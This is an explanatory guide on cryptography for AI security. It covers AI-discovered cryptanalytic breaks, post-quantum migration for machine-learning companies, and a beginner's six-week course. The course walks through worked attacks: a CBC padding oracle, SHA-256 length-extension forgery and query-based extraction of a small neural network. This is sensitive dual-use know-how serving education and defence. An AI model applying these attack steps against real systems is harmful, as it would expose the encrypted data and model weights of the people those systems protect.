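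An attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, could be tested in the same way. The best previously published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The improvement is much larger than the one for AES, though this attack also falls well short of breaking the full cipher.

### What CryptanalysisBench measures

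Two successful attacks don't show how often a model succeeds. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academic researchers, contains 191 tasks, most of them based on schemes submitted to NIST competitions. Each task works as follows:

1. The model receives the scheme's source code and documentation.
2. It looks for a weakness and writes a program to exploit it.
3. The program plays a security game against a challenger that holds the secret key, like the games that define encryption and signatures.
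4. The benchmark runs the program again with new random keys and counts the scheme as broken only if the program wins.

Forty-nine schemes had known practical attacks. The five models tested broke between 32 and 42 of them, and Claude Mythos 5 broke the most. Some successes came from memorized published attacks, but when the researchers read the models' working, they also found new routes to known breaks.

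The other 142 schemes had no published practical attack, and the models broke 6 to 12 of them at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme, using only two queries. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a public-key scheme. Other successes came from gaps in a scheme's specification that had led to weak code, so the total is not a count of new mathematical discoveries.

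The models also broke 24 to 61 weakened versions of the schemes. Another language model helped weaken many of them and sometimes introduced accidental flaws, which makes these results less reliable. The benchmark can't automatically check attacks that are too slow to run, such as the one on seven-round AES.

### Post-quantum cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and factor the large numbers behind RSA, which would break most of the public-key cryptography now in use. No such computer exists yet, but NIST has been standardising replacement algorithms for nearly a decade.

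The two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattice problems similar to the one behind the homomorphic encryption scheme described earlier. No known quantum algorithm makes these problems practical to solve at the sizes the standards use.

Quantum computers threaten AES and SHA-256 much less than they threaten current public-key schemes, so the transition to post-quantum cryptography mainly concerns key exchange and signatures. The new public-key schemes also carry a risk, because cryptanalysts have had less time to study them. SIKE, for example, reached the fourth round of NIST's competition before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

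### Why the lattice attack was "galactic"

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers about lattices, based on work by an internal research version of Claude. One described a new quantum attack on the kind of problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that rumours had spread for two weeks beforehand, including false claims that someone had broken RSA.

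The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, had seen the results in advance. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group called the scale of the attack "galactic", a term computer scientists use for a method that outperforms others only on problems too large to matter in practice.

The new attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets bigger. But slow growth doesn't help if the starting cost is enormous. Compare two invented attacks on a problem of size n:

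| n | First attack: 2^n steps | Second attack: n^(20 log₂ n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 | 2^2880 |

The second attack is quasi-polynomial and becomes faster than the first when n is large enough, but at n = 256 it is far slower. CIRG estimated that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks on the same schemes need vastly less computation and are still impractical.

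The new attack's advantage appears as n increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase security by using more blocks of that size.

The result still matters because it exploits the algebraic structure that makes these schemes efficient, and CIRG expects researchers to improve it soon. It is unknown whether any improvement will make the actual standards easier to attack. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes without this structure. CIRG recommends continuing the transition, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and standardising more schemes that rely on different mathematics.

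### The December warnings

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA told operators of US national security systems, which handle classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the White House's cybersecurity office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Neither document named an algorithm. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after reviewing Anthropic's published results.

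Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their own statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses, which they said were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to move critical systems earlier.

Newspapers then reported details that the companies had not given. On 6 December, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the laboratories had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Accounts of a *New York Times* report followed two days later. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the models had found a weakness in one version of elliptic-curve cryptography that could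 be exploited without a quantum computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) says Anthropic discovered the weakness in October and OpenAI reproduced much of the finding in November. It adds that the finding doesn't establish a breach of Bitcoin, banks or communications systems.

The official statements therefore confirm that weaknesses exist, but not that they concern elliptic curves or what an attack would cost.

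### Did the advisory point to 256-bit curves?

Before the newspaper reports, engineers had tried to infer from the NSA's technical advice which algorithms were affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves include P-256, also called secp256r1, and the Curve25519 family, which together protect much of the internet's traffic.

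Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, gives several reasons:

- The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, which singles out P-256 by omission. It also lists EdDSA, a signature method that often uses Curve25519.
- It doesn't list RSA, and it accepts RSA or P-384 for the top-level keys in certificate systems.
- It allows a key exchange that combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, although it had previously opposed such combinations. Valsorda takes this as a sign of haste, since that option is already widely available.

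Ryan Hurst, who has worked on similar migrations, finds this less convincing in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026). He points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. He thinks the urgency may simply reflect rapid progress in AI mathematics and the many years governments need to replace equipment.

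Hurst's objection greatly weakens the argument from the list, but it doesn't explain the change of position on combined key exchange. The later newspaper reports also make Valsorda's conclusion more likely, although they don't identify which curves are weak or how weak they are. The companies know what the weakness is, so their new deadline may be better evidence of urgency than the advisory's wording. But they might have chosen the same date out of concern about what their next models will find.

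Both engineers recommend nearly the same measures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was calmer and referred organisations to its existing timetable, under which those with high-value data or critical systems should finish their most important work by 1 January 2031.

### Should laboratories restrict this research?

VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. There is a reasonable case for caution, because if an attack works on ordinary computers, anyone who obtains the method could use it against systems that will take years to replace. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

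Shafi Goldwasser, the cryptographer who worked on the undetectable backdoors described earlier, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In her view, discoveries can't be assumed to stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause might only give adversaries time to find the same weaknesses first. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

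Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that halting the research would be unwise and unworkable. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. The NSA has conflicting interests because it protects American systems but breaks foreign ones. Its promotion of Dual EC, the random number generator with a suspected backdoor, gives people a reason to want a second opinion.

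Keeping an attack method secret for a while is easier to justify than stopping the search for attacks, but secrecy makes it harder for defenders to know which algorithms to replace. Valsorda and Hurst had to guess from the wording of an inventory list, and most organisations have nobody who could attempt that. CIRG asks laboratories to share what they broke, which systems resisted attack, and how hard they tried to break them. This would help defenders without giving attackers a method.

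### Where a machine learning system uses elliptic curves

A company that trains and runs models probably relies on elliptic curves in most of the places below. The third column shows whether an attacker can record data today and decrypt it after learning to break the curve.

| Use | What the curve protects | Record now, decrypt later? |
|---|---|---|
| TLS key exchange | User conversations, uploaded training data, weights sent between data centres | Yes |
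| Sending a data key to an attested server | The key that decrypts the weights | Yes |
| TLS certificates | The server's identity | No |
| Model signatures | The publisher's identity and the files' integrity | No |
| Attestation | Evidence of which software a chip is running | No |
| Logins with SSH keys, passkeys or signed tokens | The identity of staff and programs | No |

Recording encrypted traffic is a danger only where an elliptic curve is used to keep data secret. An attacker who stores traffic in 2026 and breaks its key exchange in 2032 can then read it. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. If a company upgrades its encryption later, the traffic already copied remains exposed.

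In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key service sends the data key for the encrypted weights through an untrusted machine, encrypted with a temporary public key. If that public key uses a weak curve, the machine's operator can save the message and the encrypted weights, later recover the data key from the message, and use it to decrypt the weights, however strong AES is.

Signatures differ from encryption because a forgery made in 2032 can't change the result of a check completed in 2026. But once attackers can forge signatures, they can impersonate a server, log in as an administrator or publish an altered model. With an attack that runs on ordinary computers, they wouldn't have to wait for a quantum computer.

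Intel's server processors sign attestations with the P-256 curve, and AMD's use P-384. If Valsorda is right, Intel's attestations are the more urgent problem.

### Hybrid key exchange

A hybrid key exchange runs an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. The most widely available version, X25519MLKEM768, combines a Diffie-Hellman exchange on Curve25519 with ML-KEM:

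1. The user's browser sends its half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange and a temporary ML-KEM public key.
2. The server computes the Diffie-Hellman secret. It also uses the ML-KEM public key to create a second secret and an encrypted copy of it.
3. The server sends back its own half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange and the encrypted copy.
4. The browser computes the first secret and decrypts the second.
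5. Both sides join the two secrets and derive the connection's encryption keys from the result.

An attacker who breaks the elliptic curve learns only the first secret and still can't compute the encryption keys, because they also depend on the second. If ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw like SIKE's, the first secret still protects the connection against anyone who can't break the curve.

If 256-bit curves are already weak, a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM would depend almost entirely on ML-KEM for its security, though it would still be no less secure than ML-KEM alone. This is one reason to standardise schemes based on other mathematics, as CIRG recommends.

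According to Martin, about 70 percent of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually in a hybrid. Many chatbot users therefore have this protection without knowing it. Programs that call a model directly, and servers that copy weights to one another, have it only if their own software uses ML-KEM, so their owners have to check.

### What to replace first

Valsorda and Hurst agree that key exchange comes before signatures, because of the recording problem. For a machine learning company, a sensible order would be:

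1. **Make an inventory.** Record which algorithm each system uses for key exchange, signatures and certificates.
2. **Upgrade key exchange.** Start with connections that carry weights, private training data and user conversations, and with the messages that deliver data keys.
3. **Replace login and software-update keys.** A forged login or update would give an attacker control of a system at once. Valsorda recommends new SSH keys that combine ML-DSA with an older signature method.
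4. **Replace the keys behind certificates and model signatures.** Use ML-DSA where the software supports it, and RSA with 3,072 bits or P-384 as a temporary measure elsewhere.

The company should start on hardware immediately. The NSA warns that the keys and algorithms built into a device to check its firmware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A company that buys servers in 2027 without checking may have to replace them to get post-quantum attestation.

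The amount of computation an attack needs could also change the order in which keys need attention. Each TLS connection uses new temporary keys, so an attacker whose method needs a lot of computation might decrypt only a few recorded connections. A certificate authority's root key can stay in use for decades, and breaking it once would let the attacker issue false certificates for as long as people trust the key. If a company learns that attacks on its elliptic curves are possible but need a great deal of computation, its root keys may need attention sooner.

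Replacing signatures takes longer because adding a new key doesn't remove the danger from the old one. Suppose a publisher signs its models with ML-DSA, but its users' software still accepts elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures can still get a malicious model accepted. The publisher has to create new signatures, wait for users to update their software, and then make sure the software rejects the old ones.

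Valsorda notes that software flaws that let an attacker run code on a server might still matter more than attacks on cryptographic algorithms, since an attacker who can exploit one doesn't need to break an elliptic curve.

### Cryptographic agility

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a system's cryptographic algorithms quickly and without an outage. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability, more than faith in any single algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. A company that replaces P-256 everywhere but makes ML-DSA just as hard to replace will have to repeat the work if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA.

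An agile system records which algorithm protects each file or message and lets administrators change the choice in one place. During a change, it goes through three stages:

1. All software learns to accept both the old algorithm and the new one.
2. Servers and publishers switch to the new one.
3. When nothing important still depends on the old algorithm, the software stops accepting it.

Stopping after the second stage is risky, because an attacker may be able to make two systems fall back on the weaker algorithm.

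The system also needs spare capacity. An elliptic-curve signature on P-256 takes 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420. A device or file format that reserves exactly 64 bytes for a signature can't switch to ML-DSA, however well its software is organised. The NSA therefore asks for enough processing power and memory to support future algorithms.

Hurst suggests asking suppliers, before signing a contract, to demonstrate how they would change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware, because the customer might have to replace the circuit board. He also recommends practising changes on working systems, because plans and deadlines often aren't enough. The US government told its agencies to secure their internet domain names with digital signatures by December 2009, but nearly 17 years later NIST can still find federal domains without them.

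## What a beginner should learn first

AI security courses differ in how early they teach cryptography. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (Gade, Michelfeit and Li, 2025) announced a London course whose opening part included cryptography and cryptanalysis. The bootcamp's second edition, in Singapore, listed no separate day for either. A third programme, described in AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, starts with threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) and covers attestation on the second day.

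| Course | Intended for | Length | Opening topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, August 2025 | Machine learning researchers and engineers new to security | 4 weeks | Cryptography and cryptanalysis, Linux security, breaking network protocols |
| Singapore, April 2026 | Security professionals with at least five years' experience | 7 days | Threat modelling, then attacks on models |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | People interested in AI safety, with or without a security background | 2 to 6 weeks | Threat modelling, attestation, GPU confidential computing, side channels |

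The Singapore timetable makes sense given its audience. Someone who has worked in security for five years has probably used encryption and signatures many times, so the organisers set preparatory work on machine learning instead.

The third course's aims explain its differences from the London one better than its audience does, since it also accepts newcomers. AI Security Forum wants attendees to be able to judge proposals for protecting AI systems from highly capable attackers, so each day covers one protection, usually with a real breach that it might have prevented. The London course put more weight on practising attack and defence in general.

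A course that starts with attestation still needs cryptography, because an attestation is a signed hash. A student who doesn't know what a signature proves could complete a lab on attestation without seeing why a stolen attestation key makes the attestation worthless.

### The case for starting with cryptanalysis

Breaking ciphers forces students to state exactly what the attacker knows and can do, and what counts as success. Evans argues in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018) that defences should start from clear definitions of the attacker's goals and capabilities rather than from trying to stop one particular attack.

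His team built a detector that caught 98.2 percent of adversarial examples made from handwritten digits when the attackers didn't know about it, with false alarms on fewer than 4 percent of normal images. In the team's tests, attackers who did know about the detector succeeded up to 68 percent of the time, depending on their goal and how much they could change the image.

Cryptanalysis also teaches people to distrust their own designs. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* describes a review of 13 defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018. The reviewers broke seven of the nine defences within the review's scope, although their inventors had made a serious effort to test them.

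The same talk repeats a comparison by Evans of the standards in three fields. The numbers are an attacker's chance of success:

| Field | Normal | Considered broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 |
| Computer systems | 2^−32 (1 in 4 billion) | 2^−20 (1 in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2^−1 (1 in 2) | 2^0 (every time) |

These are rough illustrations, not measurements, but the two fields do differ in attitude. Cryptographers count an attack on seven rounds of AES as progress even though nobody could ever run it, while in machine learning a defence that failed half the time could still count as a success.

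In a talk around 2022, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini pointed out that AES was "basically perfect" within six years, whereas undergraduates were still breaking newly published machine learning defences after more than six years of research. The comparison is a little unfair because the designers of AES could choose a structure that resists attack, while people defending a classifier have to keep it accurate on photographs.

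### The case for starting with infrastructure

Schneier (2020) writes in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that attackers usually bypass cryptography because everything around it is much less secure. He expects them to bypass machine learning algorithms for the same reason. For example, researchers have made a plastic turtle that a classifier mistakes for a gun, but someone who broke into the computer could simply swap the labels "turtle" and "gun".

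Recent breach data supports him. In Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, and 48 percent involved a third party such as a supplier. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) attributes another 13 percent to stolen or misused login details. The data covers November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as already used by attackers.

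In IBM's (2026) survey of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, more than 20 percent reported a breach of an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins and misconfigured cloud services, at 27 percent each. IBM's summary does not list broken encryption algorithms among the main causes.

Attacks on models still matter. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says that the most expensive AI incidents were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. It also reports that 92 percent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. But the survey included only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it can't show how much proper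 controls would have reduced the risk.

### What two attacks on LiteLLM show about keys

LiteLLM is a popular open-source tool that connects programs to language models. On 21 October 2026, its release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, in the words of LiteLLM (2026). Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes what went wrong:

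1. In May, the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool.
2. It noticed and removed the file, but didn't revoke the key.
3. In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool, where he found a token that gave him control of the company's code repositories.
4. He released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' login details. People downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours.

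The company's own system signed the malicious version, so the attacker didn't have to forge a signature. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which works like the Sigstore method for models. An attacker who controls the release system could still get it to sign malicious code.

An earlier attack, in March 2026, might have failed if LiteLLM had checked a hash. The company's build system automatically installed the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the system didn't require a specific version or check the file's hash, so it installed a malicious version that attackers had published. This exposed a token that attackers then used to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, according to PyPI (2026), which runs the main public collection of Python packages.

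These cases show why it helps to learn early how to store and revoke keys, fix software flaws and limit access, though they don't justify skipping cryptography. Only 37 percent of the organisations in IBM's survey encrypted sensitive data both in storage and in transit, and only 34 percent could see which cryptographic keys, certificates and algorithms they were using. Organisations with these gaps need to use ordinary cryptography properly, which takes far less study than inventing new attacks.

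Schneier also gives a reason not to neglect the mathematics. A hacker has to break into computers one at a time, whereas someone who can break a cipher can record everybody's traffic and decrypt it later. Software flaws cause more breaches, but a broken cipher could expose far more people at once.

A sensible compromise is to spend about three weeks on cryptographic attacks, then move on to signatures, infrastructure and models. Someone who already runs a model service should start with the infrastructure, because the service could be attacked during those three weeks.

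### Where cryptographic thinking stops helping

Some habits carry over directly from cryptography to machine learning, such as assuming that the attacker knows the design and can choose the inputs. But cryptographers can define exactly what counts as a break, which is much harder to do for a classifier.

Evans gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given a normal input x, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

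f(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, t is the wrong answer the attacker wants, Δ measures the difference between the two inputs, and ε is the largest change allowed. Evans sees three problems with it:

- Any classifier that divides inputs into classes has adversarial examples, because some inputs lie right next to a boundary.
- Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes below ε.
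- The definition treats all mistakes as equally serious.

He prefers to ask whether the altered input still does what the attacker wants. For malicious software, a program can check this. His team altered malicious PDF files until a classifier judged them harmless, then opened them in a simulated computer to see whether they still attacked it. For 162 of 500 files, inserting one particular element from a harmless file was enough. For photographs, the equivalent test is whether a person still sees the same object, and no program can determine that with certainty.

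Classifiers also lack a hardness assumption. Breaking a well-designed cipher usually means solving a problem that experts have studied for decades, while fooling a classifier usually takes only a few minutes of gradient descent. Robustness certificates come with a proof, but it covers only small changes of one kind. The undetectable backdoors described earlier are the best-known use of hardness assumptions in this area, and they help the attacker.

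Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, try to close part of this gap. They describe any AI system as two procedures. LEARN turns training data into a model, and INFER uses the model to answer a prompt. They then define two games:

- **Completeness:** with no attacker present, the system has to behave as its designers intended.
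- **Security:** an attacker receives a fixed set of powers, such as seeing the model, adding training data or changing what the model reads. He wins if he makes the system break its requirements.

A formula, φ, defines which answers meet the requirements. It can combine separate tests, such as φ1 for helpfulness and φ2 for harmlessness, and an answer must pass both. Designers can provably handle such requirements in separate modules and then combine them, much as cryptographers build a large protocol from smaller parts.

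The difficulty is writing φ. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. If a user asks when his next meeting is, "after your current meeting" is correct but useless. The framework therefore shows what a proof would have to assume, but it can't provide a test for whether an answer is good. It looks more promising for narrow rules, such as never sending a certain file outside the company, because ordinary software can check those.

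They also prove that current approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness. A model that must never reveal anything from its training data can't be fully useful, since its answers come from that data. They recommend leaving private data out of training, or letting only people who are allowed to see the data use a model trained on it.

### Week 1: Reused keystreams

The six-week course below assumes some Python and about ten hours a week. Before each exercise, the student should write down what the attacker knows and can do, and what would count as success.

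The first topic is XOR and the one-time pad. Stanford's *Day 2* is a free lesson in which students write their own one-time pad and stream cipher, with built-in tests for each function. They can then encrypt ten English sentences with the same keystream, try to recover them from the ciphertexts alone, and compare the results with the originals.

The American University of Beirut course uses Mike Rosulek's free textbook, *The Joy of Cryptography*, which has a review chapter that lets readers test whether they know enough mathematics. Beginners can leave the internal design of AES until later.

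### Week 2: The padding oracle

The second week covers why encryption needs authentication. The exercise is Serge Vaudenay's 2002 attack on cipher block chaining (CBC), an older way of encrypting long messages with AES. Cryptopals' *The CBC padding oracle* calls this attack the best known on modern block-cipher cryptography.

CBC XORs each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block, then encrypts the result with AES. To decrypt a block, the receiver reverses AES and XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block. Messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so the sender adds padding: 01 if one byte is missing, 02 02 if two are missing, and so on.

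Suppose that a server reports an error whenever the padding is wrong. An attacker who has intercepted a ciphertext can use that error to decrypt it without the key. To find the last byte of a block, he does the following:

1. He sends the server that block, preceded by a block of his own.
2. He tries all 256 values for the last byte of his own block until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted block then almost certainly ends in 01.
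3. He XORs the successful value with 01. This gives him the byte that came out of AES.
4. He XORs that with the last byte of the real previous block to get the plaintext.

For example:

| | Last byte |
|---|---|
| Value the server accepted | 59 |
| Output of AES (59 XOR 01) | 58 |
| Last byte of the real previous block | 3C |
| Plaintext (58 XOR 3C) | 64, the letter "d" |

Occasionally the server accepts the padding because the block happens to end in 02 02. The attacker can rule this out by changing the second-to-last byte and querying the server again.

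To find the second-to-last byte, the attacker sets the last byte of his own block to 5A, so that the decrypted block ends in 02 (58 XOR 5A). He then tries each value for the byte before it until the server accepts the padding 02 02. A 16-byte block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, whereas guessing the whole block at once could take 2^128.

A padding oracle attack can decrypt AES ciphertext without breaking AES itself. Each query to the server reveals only whether the padding is valid, but an attacker can combine many of these one-bit answers to recover the plaintext. Attackers can extract a neural network in a similar way, by combining the labels it returns for many queries.

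Authenticated encryption prevents padding oracle attacks because the server rejects any altered message before it checks the padding. systemslibrarian's *crypto-lab-padding-oracle* demonstrates both the attack and this defence in the browser.

Students can do the exercise on Cryptopals, a free collection of eight sets of programming challenges. *Announcing the Cryptopals Guided Tour Video 17* (Sohl, 2024) offers a video guide to the exercise, and pwn.college's *PrivKE and Block Ciphers* has a version that checks the recovered plaintext automatically. Students can leave similar attacks on RSA for later.

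### Week 3: Forging a tag by length extension

The third week covers hashes and MACs. A beginner who needs a MAC might put a secret key in front of the message and hash the two together:

tag = SHA-256(key followed by message)

A tag made by using SHA-256 to hash a secret key followed by a message can be forged, even though nobody can work backwards from the hash to the key. SHA-256, like MD5, processes its input in 64-byte blocks, and the hash is its final internal state. Anyone who has the tag can continue hashing from that state and compute a valid tag for the message with extra data added to the end.

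A toy hash shows the problem. It starts at 0. For each block, it multiplies the current state by 7, adds the block and keeps the last two digits. The key is 42 and the message has two blocks, 13 and 8:

| Block | Calculation | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (the key) | 0 × 7 + 42 | 42 |
| 13 | 42 × 7 + 13 = 307 | 07 |
| 8 | 7 × 7 + 8 | 57 |

The tag is 57. An attacker who doesn't know the key but wants to add the block 25 calculates 57 × 7 + 25 = 424 and sends the longer message with the tag 24. The server starts from the key, works through all the blocks and also gets 24, so it accepts the forgery.

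With SHA-256, the attacker also has to allow for padding. Suppose a service protects the request "user=ann&model=small" with a 16-byte key. The key and message total 36 bytes, so SHA-256 adds 28 more to fill the block: the byte 0x80, 19 zero bytes, and 8 bytes that give the length. The attacker includes those 28 bytes in the forged request, followed by "&model=large". If the server uses the last value it finds for "model", Ann gets the large model without paying for it. An attacker who doesn't know the key's length can try different lengths until one works.

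One exercise is to write a small server that checks tags made by hashing a secret key followed by the message, then write a separate program that gets a longer request accepted without the key. Cryptopals has a similar challenge with SHA-1 in its fourth set, and the Berkeley textbook's chapters on hashes and MACs are free. Students then replace the homemade tag with HMAC, the standard construction. HMAC hashes the message with the key, then hashes the result with the key again. The same attack should now fail because the tag no longer reveals a hash state that the attacker can continue from.

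The mistake was to assume that SHA-256 also worked as a MAC, which its designers never promised. How researchers find collisions can wait.

### Week 4: Signing a model and tampering with it

In the fourth week, students learn key exchange and signatures. They can work through a Diffie-Hellman exchange with small numbers by hand, then sign a small open model with the OpenSSF tool described earlier. Using their own key pair avoids adding test signatures to the public log. The exercise has three parts with known results:

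1. Verify the untouched model with the right public key. It should pass.
2. Change one byte of the weights and verify again. It should fail.
3. Sign the altered model with a different private key. It should pass with the matching public key and fail with the original one.

The last part shows why users have to know whose key to expect. The tool's documentation and the Berkeley chapter on signatures are free. Students can leave elliptic-curve arithmetic, lattice mathematics, and zero-knowledge proofs for later, but they should know which of their own systems use elliptic curves.

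### Week 5: Keys, updates and access

The fifth week deals with the failures behind the LiteLLM attacks. Students can reproduce two of them safely:

- Create an API key (a password for programs) on a test account and save it in a file. Delete the file and confirm that a copy of the key still works. Then revoke the key and confirm that the service rejects it.
- List a program's Python packages with their exact versions and hashes. Change one digit of a hash and confirm that pip, Python's installer, refuses the package in its hash-checking mode.

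After that, they can draw an attack tree for a model they use, with the attacker's goal, such as copying the weights, at the top and the different ways to reach it underneath. They can then check the tree against the list of attacks in RAND's free report on model weights. They can choose what to study next from AI Security Forum's syllabus, which includes attestation and side channels. GPU confidential computing can wait unless their job involves running models on someone else's hardware.

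### Week 6: Extracting a small network

In the last week, the student applies these habits to a model. A friend chooses the weights of a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, and the student recovers them using only queries. The student then checks the copy against the original on 10,000 random inputs. The outputs should agree apart from tiny rounding errors.

A useful extension is to round the original model's answers to one decimal place and see how much protection that gives. The 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov is free and explains the method for larger networks. A beginner can leave deeper networks, attacks that use only labels, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation for later.

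The American University of Beirut course forbids AI-written answers but lets students ask a chatbot about the material. That is a good rule for self-study too. Current language models can probably solve most of these exercises, but beginners learn to be suspicious by finding the flaws themselves.

### Toy ciphers and real libraries

Beginners should write their own ciphers and MACs, break them, and never use them to protect anything real. Brown University's *Gearup Project 1* takes this approach by having students attack the insecure systems of a fictional university, partly to learn why they should use existing libraries.

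Ordinary testing doesn't reveal most cryptographic mistakes. A programmer usually checks that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original. The server with the padding oracle passes that test, and so does a program that reuses its keystream. The homemade MAC accepts every genuine message and rejects almost every randomly altered one. Each fails only when somebody sends input designed to exploit it.

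Even correct code can leak secrets through timing. A program that compares two tags byte by byte and stops at the first difference takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes match, which may let an attacker work out a valid tag one byte at a time. Good libraries compare tags in constant time, and experts have spent years looking for less obvious leaks.

Real systems should use authenticated encryption, HMAC and signatures from a well-maintained library, with random numbers from the operating system. The developer still has to store the keys, keep nonces from repeating and install updates, because a library can't do all of that. Someone who has recovered ten sentences from a reused keystream is more likely to remember why nonces must not repeat.
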